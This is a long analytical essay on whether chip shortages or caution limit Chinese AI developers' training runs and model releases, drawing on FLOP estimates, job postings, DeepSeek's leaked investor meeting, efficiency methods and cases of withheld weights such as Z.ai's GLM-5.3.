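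The training ratio depends on two assumptions. Cunningham assumes that Ascend chips achieve 30 per cent of their rated speed, the figure Huawei reported after tuning a run on about 6,000 of its own chips. To allow for failures and restarts, he also assumes that the cluster makes progress only 40 to 75 per cent of the time. A customer with less expertise, or a cluster eight times the size, might do worse on both.

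The range of eight to ten is probably too narrow. Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days to complete a training run the size of the one behind Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five, a ratio of about ten. But his range for the Ascends is 33 to 146 days, which gives ratios from about seven to nearly thirty. His full method was to appear in a separate article, and the 950DT was not due until late 2026, so nobody had trained a frontier model on it when he wrote.

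Software also makes Huawei's Ascend chips harder to adopt. Nvidia has refined its programming system, CUDA, for more than fifteen years, while developers describe Huawei's, called CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. A Chinese company that adopts Ascend chips also risks American sanctions, because US rules in effect blacklist their use anywhere in the world. Developers trained over 90 per cent of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware.

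### What the job advertisements show

Technical papers and press reports are the usual sources on Chinese laboratories, but companies have reasons to shape both. Job advertisements are a useful check, because a company that misdescribes its machines will hire the wrong engineers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines the skills and equipment named in the June 2026 openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

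One ByteDance job post is for an engineer who will use CUDA and another Nvidia software library to speed up the company's main system for running language models, so ByteDance was still serving users on Nvidia chips. Another gives priority to applicants who have used Ascend and Cambricon chips for inference or training. Z.ai tells applicants that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth as many as the company's largest models.

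From this, Wu and colleagues offer a "best guess" that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. They make exceptions for post-training and small models. Their guess fits Cunningham's ratios, since companies would naturally use Huawei chips where the penalty is smallest and save Nvidia's for training. Meituan's LongCat, with 1.6 trillion parameters in total, is a counterexample, though Meituan was not among the six companies studied and nobody has independently verified its account.

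The advertisements also show that startups are acquiring their own compute. DeepSeek was recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, MiniMax for data centres it would build itself, and Moonshot for a mixture of rented and owned machines. Wu and colleagues found nothing about renting chips abroad, which was long a gap in the export controls. Job advertisements show what kinds of chip a company uses but not how many, so they support the claim that Chinese developers depend on scarce Nvidia chips but don't give a value for C.

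### What Lin Junyang and Liang Wenfeng said

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said that OpenAI and its peers devote a great deal of theirs to research on the next generation of models, while his own side was stretched thin and used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments.

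His range is wider than Epoch AI's eightfold gap, but Epoch AI compared single training runs, while Lin was talking about all the compute available to a laboratory. A developer with less compute can put a larger share of it into its final run. Lin also worked for a company that would like more chips, though he gained little by admitting publicly that Alibaba was behind.

The most detailed testimony comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who has given only two long interviews. In July 2026, a 42-page PDF presented as the transcript of his meeting with investors spread through WeChat, China's main messaging service. The meeting was part of DeepSeek's first round of outside fundraising, which, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself.

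DeepSeek has not authenticated the document. According to a note in the PDF, described by 姚 (2026) in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, the source is an audio file of 20 May lasting about three hours and 44 minutes. Software transcribed the speech, and an AI system then edited the text without marking who was speaking. Names and numbers may contain errors, according to the note. 姚 searched Chinese and foreign sites and found neither the recording nor any public confirmation from Liang or his company. The magazine 虎嗅网, which published the full text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), told readers that it had not heard the audio either.

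There is still good reason to think the meeting took place and that the text broadly reflects it. Reporters for China's National Business Daily, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, obtained the record, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them it was genuine. DeepSeek did not answer their questions. In May, two months before the leak, Bloomberg had reported that Liang reaffirmed his commitment to open models and general intelligence to investors. In July it reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that private discussions had become public, an unlikely reaction if the record were invented. The general content is therefore fairly reliable, but the individual numbers are not, because they come from a single machine-made transcript of Liang speaking while he was trying to raise money.

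#### Compute in the transcript

Liang attributed the gap with American companies mainly to compute. The summary printed by 虎嗅网 gives DeepSeek's stock as the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class chips, an order of magnitude below the leading American level. According to the personal blog kuber.studio, which worked from a machine translation, he said DeepSeek trails by one to two years with a twentieth of the compute, and that most of its chips had only just arrived. He guessed that the largest American models use about 800 billion active parameters, compared with about 47 billion in DeepSeek's, and said the next DeepSeek generation would have 150 to 250 billion.

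He said DeepSeek's models were as big as they were "because that is all the resources we have", and he did not think the size sufficient. He believed that larger models would keep getting better and that Chinese developers were still a long way from any ceiling. Training at American scale would take 50,000 GB300s, which he could not buy at any price. A developer that wanted to appear prudent would have looked better saying it had chosen the size.

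A common approximation is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meituan has disclosed training a model on 35 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek uses about as many, a model with 47 billion active parameters takes about 10^25 FLOP, and the next generation would take 3 to 5 × 10^25. Liang's 20,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. The next model would therefore occupy about half to four-fifths of those chips for ninety days.

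That calculation counts only the final run, which Cunningham thinks may be a fifth or less of the compute a development programme uses. On that basis, the next generation would occupy the whole fleet for between seven months and a little over a year. If these figures are roughly right, DeepSeek plans models about as large as its chips allow, as expected if C is binding. The current model is weaker evidence, because nobody outside the company knows how many chips DeepSeek had when it trained that model, so the 10^25 cannot be compared with its capacity at the time.

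However, Liang reportedly said that a compute shortage would delay DeepSeek by six months at worst, and that its only vital interest was keeping the team together. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If so, any estimate of C based on legal sales is too low for DeepSeek, by an amount only the company knows.

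#### Annotated data

Besides compute, Liang described a shortage of data for post-training, which needs examples that skilled people have written, corrected or graded. In difficult fields, this work is slow and expensive. In the translation that The Low Down (2026) published, Liang said that half of his core researchers were labelling data. He first blamed cost, saying that high-end annotation is no cheaper in China than in America and that DeepSeek could not spend as much on it as American companies do.

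Two questions later, Liang said that annotation was "not typically" a question of capital and that the bottleneck was time. He said Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only half a year and could expand only so fast, regardless of money or chips. He expected them to have largely solved the problem within a year. Perhaps the obstacle changed from cost to time after the fundraising, but Liang did not reconcile the two answers.

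A shortage of labelled data limits how capable a model becomes after pre-training but has little effect on the size of the pre-training run. A developer with this shortage could receive a large shipment of chips, train a bigger model and see less improvement than it hoped. Its rivals would then seem further ahead than the difference in compute explains, and an observer might wrongly attribute the rest of the gap to caution.

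#### "Restraint"

The word Liang repeated most in the meeting was *kezhi* (克制), or "restraint", which he called DeepSeek's core strategy. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), the *South China Morning Post* report on the meeting, described a philosophy of corporate restraint. Anyone searching the coverage for evidence of Chinese caution about AI would quickly find this passage and misread it as such.

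Liang meant restraint in taking profit and in choosing projects. 李 and 温 quote him telling investors that a company that tried to keep all the gains from AI for itself would lose, and describing restraint as a commercial consideration. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months, although Liang thought customers would buy nearly as much at twice the price. It also gives its models away. It declined to fight for the users who arrived after its success in January 2025, calling them sesame seeds next to the watermelon ahead. kuber.studio lists other things Liang refused to pursue, including video generation, a super-app, specialised agents for finance or medicine, and overtime.

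None of these refusals concerns how powerful the models are. Liang said restraint made DeepSeek more likely to achieve artificial general intelligence, a goal that a safety-minded developer might want to approach slowly. The blog's author suspects that some of the philosophy comes from DeepSeek making its scarcity part of its identity, since a company short of chips, in a market where consumers pay little, gives up less than it seems to when it renounces profit. That is plausible, but it concerns business strategy and gives no reason to think DeepSeek held back a training run.

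ChinaTalk reviewed the leaked minutes and reports that "the dangers of potential AGI never come up" in the four-hour conversation. Liang had an opportunity to raise them when he described models that learn continuously and then reach a "singularity", where they develop their own successors. He presented that stage as a milestone, although the standard worry about it is that humans could lose control.

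The failure of DeepSeek's founder to mention danger to investors in May 2026 is weak evidence of what the founder believes, since people raising money seldom dwell on how their product might cause a catastrophe. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy does mention loss of control. But the silence is evidence against the claim that concern about danger set the size of DeepSeek's models in May, because investors had asked about the compute gap, and a deliberate limit on model size would have affected the value of what they were buying.

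### The delay of R2

The delay of DeepSeek's R2 model in 2025 is the best-known case in which chips appear to have held up a Chinese developer. In January 2025 the company published R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Reuters reported the next month that DeepSeek planned to release R2, its successor, by early May, but the company had not released it by the end of that month.

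Press accounts, all citing unnamed people, gave several reasons. The Information reported in June that Liang was not satisfied with the model's performance. In August the Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips after R1, and that persistent technical problems followed. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The newspaper also reported that labelling the data had taken longer than expected, which agrees with what Liang told investors the following May.

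If the Financial Times was right, the delay had as much to do with Beijing's industrial policy as with American export controls. DeepSeek evidently had enough Nvidia chips to return to, so it lost the time it spent trying to use Chinese ones. That was still an imposed constraint, and it would have remained even if Nvidia could have sold more chips to China, as long as officials kept pressing companies to buy Chinese ones.

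Liang's dissatisfaction is harder to interpret. A founder may reject a model because it is weaker than he hoped, and the cause may be too little compute, poor data or a failed idea. None of the accounts mentions fear of what the model might do. The story is also about timing, and a delayed model can be as large as one released on time.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next generation, on 24 April 2026. The company said it had adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it had used them in some of the training. Cunningham notes that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not specify which one ran on its hardware. He concludes that Huawei's chips could plausibly handle most of DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that the evidence does not establish any role in pre-training. The problem that reportedly caused the R2 attempt to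 fail may therefore have remained unsolved a year later.

### Is the shortage overrated?

Some prominent people suggest that the limit is small or shrinking. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told students in November 2025 to expect a surplus of computing power instead of a shortage (Caixin Global, 2025). Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports the company's claim that Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, have largely overcome the American restrictions. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us".

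All three claims come from people who sell chips. Huawei wants Chinese customers to believe that its products suffice. Huang was lobbying the US government for permission to keep selling to China, and had warned President Trump that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion, so he had reason to argue that the controls achieved little. Ren was also making a prediction, which could come true despite a severe shortage in the meantime. Liang, who buys chips, expected limits on Chinese manufacturing to last up to five more years.

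Cunningham's argument deserves more weight because it rests on what Chinese companies have built. Meituan completed a very large training run on domestic chips, and he estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a programme on the scale of Kimi K3. He concludes that export controls are having more effect on how Chinese developers design their models and less on whether they can build them. If he is right, a chip shortage mainly adds cost, time and engineering work.

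His conclusion is compatible with a chip shortage that limits developers. A developer that can train a model like K3 on domestic chips with great effort still cannot train one eight times larger. Liang's claim that American scale needs 50,000 GB300s is about right by Cunningham's figures. That cluster would take about five days to train K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, and about 38 days to train a model with 800 billion on the same amount of text. The larger run would take about a year on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, and the model would be out of date by the time it finished. Chinese developers may have enough chips for good models but too few for the largest ones. The dispute is partly about whether "shortage" means too few chips for good models or too few for the largest.

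### Training, experiments or customers

DeepSeek does not seem to be short of chips for its users. Cunningham infers from its revenue and prices that its paying customers generate three to ten trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. A fleet of 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips running mostly the smaller version of V4 could handle roughly 11 to 17 trillion after allowing for failures and uneven demand. Running only the larger version, it could handle three to five trillion, which might not be enough. Serving customers on Huawei's chips lets DeepSeek keep most of its Nvidia chips for research and training.

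Liang attributed much of the damage to limits on experiments. He told investors that the talent gap between China and America was really a compute gap, because researchers who can run fewer experiments develop more slowly. He also said that the search for new ideas uses very few chips. The two remarks are consistent if thinking up a method takes little compute but testing it at scale takes a lot. A shortage of compute for such tests would worsen a company's methods without necessarily shrinking its final training run, so the size of that run would understate how much the company had lost.

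Alibaba is in a different position. Lin complained that delivery commitments consumed most of his side's compute, so Alibaba was serving customers with chips it could have used for training. C includes those chips, so Alibaba's C was larger than its training runs, which were limited by how much business the company was willing to give up for a bigger model. More chips would probably still have led to larger runs, because Alibaba could have served its customers and trained as well. But its small runs resulted from a commercial decision and are no more a sign of caution than DeepSeek's.

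## When is a smaller run simply the efficient choice?

Alibaba prioritized its customers over training a bigger model. A company can also make a commercial decision to train with less compute because less is enough. Chinese developers have a reputation for efficient engineering, but efficiency explains a small run only if the developer responds by using less compute, and many developers use the compute they save to train a better model.

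### Four ways to need less computing

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step relates the current token to earlier ones, and a small network then processes the token by itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many of these networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. According to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a router in Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 896 experts for each token and picks the top 16, while two more experts process every token. Adding experts lets the model store more, but the arithmetic per token depends only on how many experts process it.

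This design requires enough chip memory to hold every expert, however few are working. An expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, so if a few experts receive most of the tokens, the rest can stop improving. Raising the ratio of idle to working experts also brings diminishing returns. According to *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's public description of its LongCat 2.0 model, the company judged that the model had passed the best ratio and put 135 billion parameters into a table of recurring word sequences instead.

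Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster without changing the total FLOP of a training run. Storing a number in eight bits instead of 16 is less exact but takes half the memory, and chips designed for eight-bit numbers process them about twice as fast. Cunningham reports that DeepSeek trains its models in an eight-bit format called FP8, which Huawei's Ascend 910C chip does not support directly but its newer 950 series does. Moonshot used four bits for Kimi K3's parameters, but only in the stages after pre-training. If eight-bit arithmetic doubled the speed of Redleaf's ten thousand chips, they could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days instead of 3 × 10^25, which would in effect add to the chip supply.

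In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons, repeated many times in each layer. Sparse attention skips most of them. LongCat 2.0 roughly selects blocks of text, then compares the current token only with the most promising tokens in those blocks. Kimi K3 uses a related method, linear attention, which replaces the list of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so the millionth token takes no more compute than the tenth. Because the summary loses detail, Moonshot kept full attention in 24 of the model's 93 layers.

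Moonshot also lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change gives 1.25 times the compute efficiency. With better training data and methods as well, Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much capability from its compute as the previous model, Kimi K2, according to the company's own measurement in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026).

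A developer can also save compute by having a stronger model write many worked answers and training its own model to produce similar ones, a practice often loosely called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on nearly four thousand times as many. The distilled model is weaker than the original, especially if it is small. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent.

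Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. The weaker model's FLOP total excludes the compute used to build the stronger one, so a developer that relies on this method looks more efficient than it is.

### Counting the operations

The approximation behind the estimate of DeepSeek's runs has only two inputs:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

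For each token, the forward pass multiplies a number by each active parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, for a total of about six.

For LongCat 2.0, with about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active on average, the formula gives 6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12), or about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If all the parameters had been active for every token, the run would have taken about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 33 times as much.

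| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | If all parameters were active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion / 1.6 trillion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion / 2.8 trillion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^26 |

The K2 estimate is the firmest, because Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), discloses both inputs.

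Meituan confirms the inputs for LongCat 2.0 but gives no FLOP total. It says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", which allows a rough check. On Cunningham's assumptions about the chips, their working speed and the time lost to failures, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP takes 1.4 to 2.6 million chip-days, which fits Meituan's phrase. Another copy of Meituan's description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has "accelerator-hours" instead, but this is probably a mistake, since even nine million hours would be enough only if the chips ran at over 80 per cent of their rated speed.

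The estimate for Kimi K3 is weaker. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms the 104 billion active parameters, but Cunningham notes that the company has not disclosed its training token count, so he used LongCat's 35 trillion. His published estimate is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth more than the formula gives with those inputs. That discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about the token count. If Moonshot had used the same 15.5 trillion tokens as for K2, the K3 run would have taken about 10^25 FLOP, less than half the published estimate.

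The formula also leaves out attention, routing and communication between chips, and everything the developer does before and after pre-training. Epoch AI measured some of that missing compute by comparing MiniMax's and Z.ai's reported compute spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for models they released over roughly the same period. Both companies spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

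### Thrift by necessity and thrift by choice

Some Chinese efficiency is clearly a response to scarcity. Meituan's chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, and Cunningham describes how its engineers made up for the weaker chips by dividing the training work across the cluster in six ways. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told a Davos panel in January 2026 that her company had known from day one that "we don't have the luxury to just scale up the compute".

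Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that China's relative emphasis on compute-saving research grew after the export controls of October 2022. They claim only an association, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, which changed research priorities worldwide. Most of the techniques they list, such as compressing models and running them on small devices, make a finished model cheaper to use but do little to reduce the compute needed for pre-training.

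But developers outside China use the same designs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean government's programme to build a national AI model, with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. Its developers increased the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 but kept the active count the same. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) profiles several models, including gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, which can buy the chips that Chinese companies cannot. These designs also appeal commercially because a model with few active parameters is cheaper to run for customers after training.

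OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that a developer not subject to export controls can also choose a smaller run. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released the month before, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had already completed the larger run, so it had enough chips for one of that size and had not considered it too dangerous. It could have become more cautious in the six months between the releases, but GPT-5 was the more capable model, so fear of capability would be an odd explanation. Cost fits better than either chips or danger. OpenAI could get more for its money from methods such as training a model to reason step by step, which Epoch AI credits with a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations. If a Chinese company had released the same two models, many observers would have blamed the chip shortage for the smaller run.

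The GPT-5 case shows that a smaller run can be an ordinary business decision. But that does not explain why the largest Chinese runs have stayed smaller than the largest American ones, because American developers can use the same methods, including the many that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan publish.

Better methods don't necessarily make a run smaller, either. In the earlier example, a company's revenue in millions of dollars grows as 100 × ln R, where R is the size of its run, and its efficient size is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose its engineers find a way to make every FLOP worth 2.5 times as much. Revenue then grows as 100 × ln(2.5R), which adds about $92 million whatever the size of the run. Enlarging the run brings in the same extra revenue as before, so the company trains at 5 × 10^25 FLOP again and gets a better model. The run shrinks only if the company wants a fixed level of capability,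 such as enough to match a rival, in which case it can stop at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Moonshot has behaved like a company that wants a better model. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, and its training run was probably three to eight times as large, depending on the token count. Moonshot used its 2.5-fold gain in efficiency and also enlarged the run.

### How far efficiency can close the gap

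In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using it better. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI's lead was even wider. The essay's central test is whether a method helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, since equal gains would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

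Inventing better algorithms probably fails that test, because finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. On the other hand, scarcity pushes developers towards risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a leader with a huge run has more to lose if an untried method fails.

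Copying the leaders' ideas helps more, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Even a developer that knew a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders can also copy in return, especially from developers that publish their weights.

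Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the method that most clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI estimates, without much confidence, that it cuts the compute required several-fold across a broad range of tasks. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of that project, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. The method also requires access to a stronger model, which the leaders could stop offering to the public.

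Epoch AI concludes in an essay that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though it may narrow the gap several times over. This is an informed judgement based on patchy evidence, and Kimi K3 provided an early test of it three months later. At its release, K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of test results, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. That is closer than the essay might suggest, but Moonshot AI itself acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience".

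### Is wide use the real goal?

Another explanation is that China cares less about having the largest model than about getting AI into factories, shops and hospitals. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, a transcript of Zhang's panel, contains the fullest version of this argument. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said that the national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 never mentions artificial general intelligence or chips. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Dowson Tong of Tencent added that Chinese customers want a good return on their spending and that different tasks call for different models. A company that sells to such customers has little reason to pay for the largest run it can manage.

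The argument is plausible for Tencent and for government policy. Gong warned against reading too much into the plan, because he thinks the government understands the importance of both general intelligence and chips. Leaving them out of the plan does not limit anyone's training run. The panel was also a chance to present China's approach favourably to foreign investors, and a speaker can praise wide use without mentioning that the largest models are out of reach.

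The efficiency argument fits the developers closest to the frontier badly. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told his investors that he wanted bigger models but lacked the chips for them. When Moonshot announced K3, it boasted of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and noted that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in the report that open developers have improved what happens after pre-training while barely changing the size of their models, and that the gap with the strongest closed models will widen unless pre-training catches up. After K3's success, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of compute.

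Wide use also competes with large training runs for chips, so a policy that brings in many more users leaves less capacity for training and worsens a chip shortage unless the supply grows. If a preference for wide use kept a company's runs small, the reason would still be commercial or political. Nobody on the panel argued that larger models were dangerous.

### What a FLOP total can still show

A FLOP estimate is still useful for identifying large differences between models of similar design and date. A twofold error, such as the one K3's token count could cause, matters little when the largest runs in two countries differ eightfold. The developer's limits on chips, cost and danger at the time must also have been at least high enough to allow a run of the estimated size.

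Training compute is a poor measure of how capable a model is, and so of how dangerous it might be. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Cunningham points out that K3 probably used about a quarter of that, yet only three models scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index when K3 came out. If Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement is accurate, K3's 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP was equivalent to about 5.5 × 10^25 at K2's efficiency. Anyone who read the smaller number as a sign of moderation would have missed more than half of the increase in effective compute from K2 to K3.

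Capability per FLOP is more informative because thrift and caution affect it differently. A developer short of chips tries to get as much capability as it can from each operation, while one worried about what its model could do would limit the capability itself and have no safety reason to get more from each operation. Moonshot increased both run size and capability per FLOP between K2 and K3, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to stop at K2's level because of danger. The measure is imperfect because developers can tune models to particular tests, and because training on a rival's outputs raises capability per FLOP by drawing on compute the rival used.

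## What have Chinese developers held back, and for what reasons?

Decisions about release are easier to interpret than decisions about training. A developer with a finished model can upload its weights within a day and knows it can, so withholding them almost always meets the first two conditions for safety-motivated restraint. The open questions are whether the developer chose freely and whether fear of harm was the deciding reason.

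The table lists the cases from 2026, none of which is a pause in training like those American developers announced that year. It omits DeepSeek's delayed R2 model because press reports attributed the delay to chips and data. The last row describes a rule for future models, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported the day after DeepSeek published it.

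| Date | Developer | What outsiders could not get |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba, Xiaomi | The weights of six announced models |
| 14 August | Z.ai | The weights of GLM-5.3, for about two weeks |
| November | Tencent | Some of the offensive cyber skills of Hy4 |
| By November | Moonshot | Some of the offensive cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| By November | Alibaba | The weights of its newest flagship Qwen model |
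| 3 December | DeepSeek | The weights of any future model at the global frontier in a dangerous field, unless DeepSeek can show a margin of safety |

### The delayed weights of spring 2026

By early April 2026, four Chinese companies had announced models whose weights they had not yet published. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) names MiniMax-M2.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-pro, and three versions of Z.ai's GLM-5. Each company said its model needed more work and the weights would come later. The delays all began within about sixty days of one another.

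The article offers three guesses about why the weights were late. Regulators might have given every company the same private guidance, since China's AI rules had tightened in 2025. The companies might each have decided that releasing weights for free gave their research to Western competitors. Or government bodies might have informally brought the companies together. None of these guesses is about the models being dangerous. The article is decent evidence that the weights were late, but it is poor evidence of the reason because it cites no official, document or company insider for any of the guesses.

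A commercial motive would also explain the timing, since customers have to pay the developer to use the model while its weights are unavailable. Rivals releasing models in the same season have the same incentive, so they could all withhold weights without coordinating. Webster gives a similar explanation for why Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 on its own service.

Later events make a general order to stop less likely. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks of Chinese AI, found in June that at least seven Chinese developers were releasing highly capable systems with open weights. In August, Webster noted that open releases had continued even though observers had been predicting since January 2025 that Chinese models would be forced to close. If regulators did give guidance in the spring, it was either short-lived or narrow. The spring delays fail the fourth condition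 because there is no sign that fear of harm played a part.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 through its coding products and its API, which lets other programs use the model on the company's servers. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported in November that Z.ai had published the weights in August, after security reviews and after warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

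Z.ai could point to a specific danger. The table shows Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The GLM-5.2 figures come from My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Nobody had independently verified the results when Z.ai announced them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
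|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

If Z.ai's account is true, it meets all four conditions, since it could have published GLM-5.3 on 14 August, knew that it could, and waited because the model might help attackers. But it held back access for only two weeks, and safety may not have been the reason. In April, Z.ai delayed the weights of three other models without giving a safety reason. Because it routinely sells access to a model before publishing it, it might have waited two weeks with GLM-5.3 even if the model had been harmless.

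Z.ai's warnings to software maintainers are better evidence of concern, because a company interested only in sales would not have needed to issue them. Working with Chinese security teams, Z.ai found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. At launch, it had publicly disclosed only 53 and was still notifying the affected projects about the rest. Two weeks is a short time to fix more than two thousand flaws, so some were probably still open when anyone could download a model able to find them.

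Some of Z.ai's safeguards also depend on keeping the model on its own servers. The company said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, and reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can skip the screening and monitoring. The verification scheme protects the published version only if Z.ai removed those functions from it, and neither report mentions Z.ai doing so. Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but users can undo this training once they have the weights.

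Z.ai did not hold back in training. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and put more computing power, tasks and practice environments into post-training. The company said cyber skills improved faster than it expected, and it responded by adding safeguards to the stronger model. Anyone tracking only pre-training compute would have seen no change between the two versions, although the score for writing working attacks more than doubled.

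Z.ai presented openness as a safety measure in its publicity. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools as much as the few organisations that Anthropic allows to use Mythos, and it started a programme to audit selected open-source projects. A developer that publishes a powerful model may therefore have considered the danger and concluded, perhaps wrongly, that defenders gain more than attackers.

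### The Commerce Ministry's draft

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government gave companies a new reason to withhold models when the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding forty technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts fourteen bans and twenty-six licence requirements. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), twenty-three of the forty concern AI, and most of the others concern solar power and biomedicine.

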